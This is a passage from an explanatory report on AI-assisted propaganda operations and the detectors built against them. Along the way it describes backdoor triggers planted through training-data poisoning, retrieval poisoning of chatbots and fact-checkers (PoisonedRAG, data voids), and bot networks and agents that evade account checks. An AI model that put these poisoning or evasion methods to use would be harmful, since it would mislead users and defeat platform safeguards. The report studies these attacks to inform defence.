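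The defence also had some advantages in the test. The researchers picked components that had done well against these kinds of attack, and they tested defences against only the simplest rewriting. An attacker who knew how LSABRE worked could look for rewrites that its checks miss. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones might be easier or harder to fool. The accounts date from 2020, before bots that used language models were common, so the study doesn't show how well a language model would recognise bots whose posts are written by another language model.

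### Detectors trained on language-model bots

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built specifically for such accounts. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to process the text in an account's profile. A second network takes in numerical profile data, the order of tweets, replies and retweets, and scores from two detectors of machine-written text. TRACE-Bot measures how repetitive an account's behaviour is by compressing its sequence of actions, much as a computer file is compressed, because a repetitive sequence shrinks more than a varied one.

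The researchers tested the detector on the fox8 accounts and on BotSim-24, a dataset with simulated bots. They compared it with 11 other detectors, including CACL, which uses the communities in a network, and LMBot, which adds network information to a language model.

| Detector | fox8 accuracy | BotSim-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| TRACE-Bot, profile data only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
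| CACL | 98.03% | 97.00% |
| LMBot | 89.69% | 48.50% |

These scores show that a detector can learn to recognise a botnet after somebody has found it, but they are much weaker evidence that it can find a new one. The researchers split the fox8 dataset at random, so TRACE-Bot was trained and tested on different accounts from the same botnet. The test portion contained about 456 accounts, so the scores mean that TRACE-Bot made seven mistakes and CACL made nine.

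The result for profile data is also suspicious. If tweets and behaviour add nothing, something specific to the dataset may make the bots' profiles easy to recognise. The people in the fox8 dataset came from collections made in 2019 or earlier, while Yang and Menczer collected the bots in 2023. Any account created after 2019 therefore had to be a bot. Wang and colleagues don't say whether TRACE-Bot relied on creation dates, but the profile data included them. They acknowledge that they tested the detector only on English-language Twitter data and didn't thoroughly evaluate it on older kinds of bot.

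### Was bot detection ever as accurate as claimed?

Hays and colleagues found similar problems across the field when they trained very simple classifiers on 11 popular datasets. Each classifier applied at most four yes-or-no tests in a row to an account. On most of the datasets with published results for comparison, these classifiers were within five percentage points of the best reported accuracy.

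Models trained on some bot datasets often do little better than guessing on others, which suggests that bots are not that easy to recognise. The earlier test on TwiBot-20 was one of ten in which the researchers left out one dataset and trained on the others. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of people that a model labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 52% and 57% on six of the ten datasets. They scored 77–84% on three others, but those shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

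Even bots of the same type differed from one dataset to another. Simple rules could identify which dataset a spam bot came from by picking up differences in how researchers had gathered the accounts. In one dataset, the account's creation date was a strong clue, probably because the team had collected active spam accounts over a few months and Twitter removed such accounts quickly.

The labels used to train and test bot detectors are also unreliable. Gallwitz and Kreil, cited by Hays and colleagues, checked individual accounts in popular datasets and found many people wrongly labelled as bots. A detector trained on those labels would learn to repeat the mistakes, and a test that used them would count the mistakes as correct. Other studies found that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Some accounts don't fit either label, such as a person who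 schedules some posts with software, or a university account run by several employees.

An account's bot score can also change even if its owner stays the same. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, whom Hays and colleagues also cite, found that one tool gave different results over time as accounts became more or less active. A researcher who ran it in different months could therefore get different estimates of how many bots took part in a debate.

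Botometer's developers had already replied to earlier critics in their 2022 guide to the tool. Yang and colleagues objected to people who picked small sets of accounts with many false positives and used them to argue that no detector works or that social bots don't exist. They called such arguments "cherry-picking and strawman" and asked critics to share their hand-checked accounts so that developers could improve the models.

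The developers also reported an AUC of 0.99 for Botometer, which means it would score a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen person 99% of the time. But they tested it on accounts from the same collections they used for training, a practice that Hays and colleagues later showed to be misleading. The developers said that the figure applied to accounts resembling the training data and that accuracy may fall on new kinds of account. They also wrote that there is no agreed definition of a social bot and that even experts can't classify some accounts.

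Critics of bot detectors are right that a high score on a standard dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work well elsewhere. But the fox8 botnet is good evidence that bots exist, and a detector can still help a researcher decide which accounts to examine, as long as the researcher checks a sample by hand and doesn't use the scores to count bots.

### Less data for outside researchers

Better test sets would require fresh data, which has become harder to get from X. To score an account, Botometer needs its 200 most recent tweets and any recent tweets that mention it. Botometer collected these through Twitter's API, which lets software request data from the platform. One set of access credentials was enough to check up to 43,200 accounts a day, and by 2022 Botometer was handling about 250,000 queries daily.

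In 2023, Twitter suspended free API access for researchers. Yang and Menczer warned that this could make it impossible to repeat their study or find similar botnets. They had used the API to search several months of tweets for the refusals and to collect the accounts' follower lists. Without it, outsiders can still look at individual profiles, but these reveal little, as fox8 shows.

Datasets also become less useful with age. Some contain only account numbers, so researchers have to download the profiles and tweets again, and by then many accounts may have changed or disappeared. Hays and colleagues left out two such datasets because too much time had passed.

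The 2026 studies relied on existing data. Orenstein and Birman used accounts from 2020, and the TRACE-Bot team used a botnet from 2023 and a simulation. This may be partly because labelled accounts are expensive to produce, but it means the detectors haven't been tested on the bots now active on X. X can see far more than outsiders can, including technical traces that don't appear in public profiles, but outsiders can't check its figures for the accounts it removes or the bots that remain.

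## Can false content corrupt what detectors and AI systems learn from or look up?

Yes, an attacker can plant false content in the data a model learns from, or in the pages a system retrieves when it checks a claim. Planted training data has corrupted models in experiments, but only planted pages have clearly caused wrong answers in ordinary use, where chatbots that search the web have repeated propaganda.

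Poisoning training data and planting web pages both differ from fooling a finished detector, where the attacker has to disguise each text. Poisoned training data can make a model mislabel texts the attacker never touched, and the errors can last until developers retrain it. Planted web pages don't change the model, so blocking them ends the attack. But they can affect answers within hours, while poisoned training data has no effect until the next training run.

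### Tying a phrase to a label

Suppose the simple sentiment classifier that adds up word weights has never seen the brand name "Norvale", so the name has a weight of zero. "Norvale's new phone is a disaster" scores −1.6, which is negative. An attacker then plants posts in the training data that mention Norvale and are labeled "positive", and the next round of training raises the name's weight to +2.0. The same sentence now scores +0.4, which is positive. Texts that don't mention Norvale get nearly the same labels as before, so a routine accuracy test would probably miss the change. Security researchers call such a hidden association a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it a trigger.

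Poisoned training examples can change how a sentiment classifier treats a brand name without mentioning it. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2021), Eric Wallace and colleagues added 50 examples to a classifier's training data, none of which mentioned "James Bond", and the classifier then often labelled texts containing that name as positive. A developer who searched the data for the name would not find these examples. The defences the researchers proposed either lowered accuracy or needed extra work from human labellers.

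### Detectors that retrain on platform data

Bots change, so a platform has to keep retraining its detectors on recent posts and accounts. If it uses the old detector's decisions for some of the new labels, that detector's mistakes can carry over. The detector in the first worked example caught 80 of 100 bots and wrongly flagged 45 of 900 people. The 20 missed bots would enter the next training set labeled "human", making up 2.3% of the 875 accounts with that label.

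Random mistakes at that rate would do little harm. But the bots that evaded the detector may have something in common, such as posts written by the same language model. If few real users share that trait, the next detector could learn it as a sign of a human account. Bots could also report genuine posts as false, which would add wrong "fake" labels if the platform trained a detector on reports without checking them.

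Su, Cardie and Nakov trained a detector on data in which every machine-written article was real, and it missed nearly all machine-written fakes. This is an extreme case, and an attacker would rarely control so much of the data. Attackers can also target detectors that rely on how a story spreads. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that plant a sharing pattern in the training data so that a rumour detector fails on stories that spread that way.

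Fact-checking models can learn from bad evidence too. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested a system that finds sentences related to a claim and passes them to a classifier for a verdict. For each claim in the training data, they had a language model write five sentences supporting the wrong verdict, and the classifier was trained on them. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to cover contractors' sick pay, and a planted sentence cited "official company statements" denying it.

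The planted sentences made up 7.4% of the evidence collection for LIAR-RAW, which has six possible verdicts, and 3.1% for RAWFC, which has three. In the worst case on LIAR-RAW, F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative drop of 47%. The largest drop on RAWFC was 15%. These figures come from single training runs, and the LIAR-RAW classifier was weak even without the attack.

The evidence the system retrieved during the test was clean, so the 47% does not measure the effect of false evidence on a working fact-checker. The classifier did worse because it had learned the wrong relationship between evidence and verdicts. The attack was also large, with more than 58,000 planted sentences across the two datasets, and it targeted the claims the developers would train on. A filter that compared the retrieved sentences with one another and dropped the outliers removed 70–86% of the planted text.

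No published investigation appears to show a real campaign poisoning a sentiment classifier or fake-news detector. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because platforms keep their training data secret and a well-made backdoor barely changes a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### When the first results are false

An automated fact-checker usually reads only the first few pages or passages that its search returns. If it reads ten pages, five planted pages about a major news event would have to outrank hundreds of genuine reports to be included, but five about an obscure claim may be the only pages on the subject. The language model can then summarise its sources accurately and still give the wrong verdict.

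Qazi and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on ordinary question-answering systems. It planted five passages for each target question and made GPT-4 give the attacker's answer 90–99% of the time. Some newer fact-checkers are harder to mislead because they split a claim into smaller questions and search for each one. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Planted pages that only repeat the story won't show who published it first, and a search for that leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website.

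He and colleagues attacked two fact-checkers of this kind, DEFAME and InFact, with false evidence written for the smaller questions as well as the main claim. They used claims from AVeriTeC, a collection that draws on 50 fact-checking organisations. The attack's success rate was 8.9–21.2% higher than PoisonedRAG's, and it needed about 6–13% as many planted documents to match it.

Part of the gain came from reading the fact-checkers' explanations of their verdicts, which raised the success rate by up to 12.4%. Explanations let readers check the reasoning, but they also show an attacker which evidence to contradict. The researchers made one step easier for the attacker by putting their documents directly into the collection that the fact-checkers searched. On the open web, a search engine would first have to find the pages and rank them highly.

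Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) included that step in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. A data void is a topic with little or no reliable material. The researchers invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims.

The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a cited source. The figure was 42.3% for pages on sites that search engines were more likely to index. Given the group sizes, the other pages must have hardly ever appeared. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

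The 31% includes every answer that used, cited or listed the planted page, whether or not it endorsed the false claim. But only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a page included a warning. The questions also contained the invented terms or claims, as if the user had already heard of them. A broader question would probably not have led to the planted pages.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

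The Pravda network, which French investigators call Portal Kombat, is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false narratives from 150 of the network's websites (AI Incident Database). Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. They said the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and was deliberately targeting AI models rather than human readers.

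Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda websites were linked in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

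Some of the gap could come from the choice of questions. Three of the 13 were easier because they concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. But five came from NewsGuard's own report, and even if all 21 failures had been among the 160 answers to those five, the failure rate on those questions would have been 13%. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard hadn't released its full questions or scoring rules, so outsiders couldn't check. The two tests also covered different chatbots, and both used too few questions to support firm conclusions about them.

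The second disagreement is over the cause. All 34 answers with Pravda links responded to narrow questions that closely matched stories on the network's sites, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims had one. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, and that there is little evidence of "grooming", a deliberate effort to shape AI models by flooding the web.

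The pattern of links is good evidence for data voids, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate effort. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it means to, and Guerra and colleagues showed that somebody can create one on purpose with a single page. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. NewsGuard's position is also closer to theirs than the dispute suggests, since its co-chief executive, Crovitz, had blamed the same gaps for chatbots' errors in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Researchers can find chatbots' failures by testing their answers, but they can't determine what the network's owners intended that way.

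Two tests from 2026 covered a wider range of state propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in which six chatbots answered two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* analyses 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications. The table also uses the full breakdown of NewsGuard's 2025 results, which Gizmodo reported.

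| Test | Repeated the falsehood | Unclear or no answer | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 5% | Not separated | Not separated |
| NPR, 2026 | About 25%, including muddled answers | Counted as failures | About 75% |
| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs*, 2026 | 3% | 16% | 81% |

The tests used different questions, models and scoring rules, so the table can't show whether chatbots have improved. Their results also differ on which kind of failure is more common. In the study of 63 fabrications, unclear answers were about five times as common as repeated falsehoods, but in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, repeated falsehoods were more common than non-answers. One answer in NPR's test presented a fabricated story as a French magazine's reporting and mentioned no doubts until the sixth paragraph.

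NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots challenged a false story more often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results challenged it less often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

The Pravda sites may also be a small part of the problem. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 queries in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Sources linked to the Russian state appeared in 18% of the answers. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. An answer can cite a source without agreeing with it, but a reader may still take the link as a sign that the source is reliable.

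### The Talarico video

Alyukov and colleagues thought users were unlikely to come across this kind of disinformation in normal conditions, because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. A case from October 2026 shows that a topic of wide interest can also be poorly covered if it is new enough.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The speaker claimed to be a former student, and the video was probably AI-generated. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. She adds that researchers linked the video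 to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy.

The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. The sources that AI Overview cited didn't mention it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), which identified the video as fake, is dated 21 October, the day of NewsGuard's test.

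The claim was only a day old, so the tools almost certainly found it on the web rather than in their training data. Both companies had announced safeguards for the election in September. NewsGuard's test doesn't show how many voters asked such a question, or whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots and thinks it may have benefited from them by accident. But voters had reason to ask about the accusation, and were most likely to do so while the video was spreading and corrections were still scarce.

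### Propaganda in training data

Blocking a website stops a chatbot from retrieving it, but doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. It found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

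Common Crawl collects roughly two billion items a month, so 40,000 would be 0.002% of one month's collection. DFRLab replies that the share will be much higher on subjects that matter to Russia and that few others write about. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. In the main test, though, the model learned from those documents to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Changing a model's output about a war is a different task, because its training data also includes many other accounts of the war.

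DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda reaches a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article about Ukrainian "biolabs" by RT, Russia's state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from a website run by Doppelgänger, a Russian propaganda campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta, which makes Llama, may have filtered those pages out, or they may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them.

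DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT test supports this in the sense that Llama learned from at least one piece of propaganda. It doesn't show that a chatbot would present the biolabs story as true, since a model can memorise a text and still generate answers that contradict it. DFRLab also couldn't test the Pravda network properly, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared.

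Some developers now try to remove such material before training. In its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta said it was taking steps to block Portal Kombat sites from both training data and retrieval. It treated the network's plan to influence AI models as a hypothesis, but noted that developers could pick up propaganda by accident even if the network had no such plan. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company filters out content from "known influence operations and espionage-linked sources". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, describes removing sites that are under EU sanctions or in the Pravda network. The model's developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects.

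A list of banned websites can only cover sites that investigators have found, and it misses copies of their articles posted elsewhere. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. Filtering by topic catches more copies, but it can remove honest reporting and articles that quote a false claim to correct it.

Losing those corrections could make a model worse at recognising propaganda. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. Some of that difference may be due to news coverage, since fact-checkers tend to choose stories already attracting attention. But the models often echoed the wording of fact-checks published before their training ended, which suggests they had learned from the corrections.

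## Do real propaganda operations attack detectors on purpose?

Investigators have found software and internal files showing that operators deliberately evade the checks platforms run on accounts. There is much less evidence that they deliberately attack models that judge content. One Iranian opposition operation kept shared lists of banned words and ways to avoid detection. But no public investigation seems to have caught a propaganda operation trying one wording after another on a detector until something gets through, as laboratory attacks do.

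### What would show intent?

Evasion is incidental when posts get past a filter that no one tried to fool. Suppose an operator publishes one claim in 500 wordings and a platform's filter blocks 300. The other 200 have evaded the filter, but the operator may have varied the wording only to keep readers from noticing that one person wrote every post. In a content attack, the operator changes a text or image so that a model will mislabel it. In account evasion, the operator hides the signs that an account is fake, for example by connecting through a computer in the country where its supposed owner lives.

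Internal documents can settle whether an operation attacks detectors on purpose if they state that aim, but operators write many of them to impress somebody. According to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their work for their bosses. Software that submits drafts to a classifier and keeps the ones that pass would be better evidence, because it has few uses besides evading detectors.

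A change of tactics after a platform removes accounts is harder to interpret. Meta describes one such change in its August 2026 threat report. Doppelgänger, the Russian campaign, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same methods, now aimed at Hungary. Hungary was about to hold an election, which explains the new target at least as well as pressure from Meta does. Doppelgänger's operators also set up several smaller campaigns alongside it. Meta attributes this to years of enforcement, which is plausible, but it offers no documents from the operators to confirm it.

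### Getting past account checks

A Russian bot farm that US authorities disrupted in July 2024 is a clear early example of account evasion. The Justice Department seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. The operators ran fake personas with software called Meliorator. According to an advisory from US, Canadian and Dutch agencies, Meliorator could disguise the accounts' IP addresses, which show where a user connects from, and bypass two-factor authentication. People reading the posts see neither IP addresses nor login checks, so the developers must have built these functions to evade the platform or investigators.

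Meta found similar precautions in several of the networks it removed, mostly in the first half of 2026:

- An Iranian network aimed at Americans connected only through US and Canadian addresses.
- A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers that matched the places where its personas claimed to live.
- An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept the operators and devices for each of its brands separate, and held spare accounts in reserve in case Meta removed the ones in use.
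- A Russian network aimed at Hungary used dormant Pages, some of which it had created months earlier and filled with genuine news. It renamed them all at the same time just before the campaign, which left a pattern of its own.

Companies also sell account evasion as a service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a platform that mainly targeted Malaysia and that Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Each one behaved like an ordinary account for a while before joining a campaign, and the software regularly renewed each account's cookies and IP address. The operators' dashboard credited the accounts with millions of views, a figure Anthropic couldn't verify and a seller has an incentive to inflate. Anthropic saw the operators use Claude to build the evasion logic, so the evidence that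 they meant to evade detection is much stronger than the evidence that they succeeded.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how people using China-linked accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and interactions on several platforms. They also had it polish internal work reports that discussed operational security (keeping the operation hidden).

The newest cases involve AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks without a person directing each step. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the investigation. US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in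 China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The agents used Chinese open-source models. US officials said developers had manipulated these models so that the agents could evade safeguards for verifying users. If so, these campaigns also evaded account checks on purpose.

One of the two firms, IntelEye, disputes that it was running an influence campaign. Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the company, which is based in Tel Aviv. According to the investigation, it operated about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before an election. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Sellek said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments hadn't boosted engagement much.

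Posting on both sides is consistent with a research project, but also with a firm testing a product before it had a client. Some of the 9,000 dead accounts may never have worked, since sellers of fake accounts don't always deliver what they promise, so the figure doesn't mean that platforms caught 90% of the bots.

### Wording that varies for other reasons

In Anthropic's clearest example of mass rewriting, any evasion of detectors looks incidental. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that it says used Claude to rewrite real articles with a political slant. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes ran the same story with opposite political slants. A filter that looks for repeated text might miss some of these versions. But the operators had a commercial reason to vary them, because the sites served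 readers in different countries and, in Anthropic's view, the operators took whichever side was paying.

The rewriting didn't hide the network either. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic treated this as a sign of coordination, even though the operators had adjusted the tone of each article for its region. All the sites also shared infrastructure linked to one account.

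One person in Kenya had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. The same person used an identical template to advertise retail brands. An advertiser mainly wants posts to sound like real customers, so the instruction was probably meant to fool human readers rather than detectors.

Other operations made little effort to vary their content. Anthropic linked a network of about 300 accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and on 4 June 2026 accounts in that campaign posted near-identical graphics under a single hashtag. Meta found part of a pro-Ukrainian network posting the same text from different accounts in quick succession. That network already used language models to write unique articles, so its operators could easily have varied these posts too if they had worried about filters for repeated content.

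### The closest cases to a content attack

The best candidate for a deliberate content attack is an operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its members shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, to which they added lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. It's unclear whether the banned words were meant to get past a content filter. The group's early posts deliberately avoided naming the MEK, so the list may have been meant to keep the agent from revealing the group to readers. Anthropic doesn't say which words were banned.

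In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator told Claude to remove the formatting habits that make text look machine-written. This was certainly deliberate, but it would disguise who wrote the text rather than whether it was true. Anthropic believes the aim was deniability. Much of the material was broadcast on an FM radio station, with no text classifier screening the scripts, so the operator was probably thinking of human audiences rather than detectors.

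Some operators hide content from reviewers instead of rewording it. Meta found advertisements from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind Doppelgänger, that sent users through complicated chains of redirects and used geofencing. Geofencing makes a page respond differently depending on the visitor's location, so a person or program checking the link from another country may never see the propaganda, and the operator then has no need to disguise the text. Laboratory attacks on fake-news detectors give the detector the text, so they don't test this method.

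A network based in France and Spain, probably working for Russians, got around Meta's restrictions on political advertising. It advertised patriotic but non-political material to build an audience, then put political posts in those followers' feeds without paying to promote them. Meta describes this as an attempt to avoid its policy. The advertisements weren't adversarial examples, because a model that labelled them "not political" would have been right.

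Anthropic also found a China-linked operator planning to have many accounts simultaneously report journalists from the Uyghur diaspora. An operator can organize mass reporting without knowing how any model works, but the reports could put wrong labels into the training data of a detector that learns from them. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone carried out the plan.

None of these operators appears to have tested content against a classifier and used the result to improve the content. A Russian espionage group in the same report did this with malware. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its tools, and modified and rebuilt any detected tool until it went undetected. This is the loop of a black-box attack. It is easier with malware because anyone can buy antivirus software and test against it in private. Propaganda operators can test against a platform's moderation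 model only on the platform, where they can lose an account with each failed attempt.

### Ranking software as a target

Operators deliberately try to manipulate one kind of model, the software that decides which posts and pages people see. Meta removed an Israel-based network of 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that it thinks worked for several paying clients. Clusters of automated accounts in the network used an AI company's API to write comments that suited each post. They left these comments under posts by the network's main accounts to make them look popular and increase their reach. The operators called this tactic "Mother-Child".

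The Malaysian platform let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. LKM instructed Claude to include three or four internal links in every article, which Anthropic says was meant to raise the sites' search rankings.

Flooding can also bury information. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese government filled X's search results with pornography during political unrest so that its citizens couldn't find news. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, quotes Bier as saying the campaign drew on 5–10 million accounts registered before X tightened its sign-up rules. If that is right, the operators avoided the new rules by using old accounts.

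Some operators run their own biased surveys instead of distorting somebody else's measurements of public opinion. Meta found that ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, ran surveys with leading questions under the name of an invented research institute in Moldova, then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. This has the same effect as flooding a sentiment classifier, but the operators don't need to know which classifier anyone uses.

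### Operations that barely needed bots

Two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", relied largely on people who didn't know they were helping (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). In Dark Clark, Russians ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have done their research in good faith and wrote much of what the centre published. Because people wrote that material, a detector for machine-written text would have been right to pass it.

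With ChatGPT's help, the Russians forged documents that looked like leaks and scripted fake audio. Some of these forgeries spread so far that officials issued denials. But the operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also describes operatives using it to update their bosses. In the published accounts, these reports concern stories the operatives had placed. The accounts mention no attempt to fool a content-based detector, which is mild evidence that nobody was rewarding the operatives for doing so.

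The Iranians behind "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. One of the outlets had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operation also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

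In the laboratory, a model rewrites a fake story to imitate a respected newspaper. These operators got real publications to print their articles, which helps them persuade readers and get past any detector that treats the publisher as a sign of reliability. Publishing this way also seems to reach more people. Investigators rate operations on a six-category scale of how far their content spreads, and OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Seven of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported were in Category 3 or below. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

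### Meta's case for watching behaviour

Meta identified some use of generative AI in every covert network in its August 2026 report. Some networks used it only for profile photos, while others had what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", whose photos, videos, biographies and research articles were all AI-generated. Meta writes that generating content with AI, once an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators, is now close to standard.

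Meta nevertheless says its defences still work, because it looks for deception and coordination rather than judging what accounts post. The Israel-based network shows why this could be true. A language model can make every comment different and relevant, so the text of a single comment may reveal nothing. But the comments only help the network's main accounts if they appear under those accounts' posts, and more than 1,000 accounts that keep commenting on the same few others form a pattern. The fox8 accounts were easier to recognise as a group for a similar reason.

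Content models also have nothing to analyze when an account doesn't post. In the fraud section of its report, Meta describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, most of them dormant. Meta thinks the makers were probably storing them to sell later as older accounts.

But AI can also weaken behavioural detection. If each account in the Israel-based network had made nine comments on unrelated posts for every one on a main account, the pattern would have been fainter. Writing ten times as many comments used to require ten times as much labour, but a language model can write them with very little. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told *The New York Times* that agents can blend in and look more like human users. In August, the month before the newspaper's investigation appeared, Meta said it hadn't yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale, and described the defenders'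 advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite".

### The networks nobody catches

Meta can report only the networks it finds. If its methods missed every careful network, its report would still show behavioural detection working in every case it covers. The report is therefore good evidence that these methods catch some operators who use AI, but it can't show what share they catch.

Meta might miss some operations without outside help. In one case in the report, it found a Russian network on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. The network promoted the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank with AI-generated analysts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the ChatGPT accounts behind it. The network had just 24 accounts and Pages and a few hundred followers, so Meta's systems may have had little to detect.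 Anthropic also relied on outside tips for some of its cases. OpenAI tipped it off to the Kenyan operation, and investigators who track the Wagner Group tipped it off to the one in the Central African Republic.

Independent searches would allow a rough estimate of the total. Biologists estimate animal populations by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If Meta found $n_1$ networks on its platforms, an outside team found $n_2$, and $m$ of them were the same, the estimated number of networks would be

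$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose Meta found 12 networks, the outsiders found six, and three were on both lists. Meta would have caught half of the networks the outsiders found, which suggests it caught about half of all networks, so the total would be about 24. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that all networks are equally easy to find. But the searches aren't independent when the two groups share tips, and networks with careful operators are harder to find. Both problems usually make the estimate too low.

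Few outsiders can now conduct such a search. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) argues that the US has dismantled much of its capacity to study foreign influence, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta has a stake in the argument because she helped run one of the research projects that US officials have attacked, but the centre's closure isn't in dispute.

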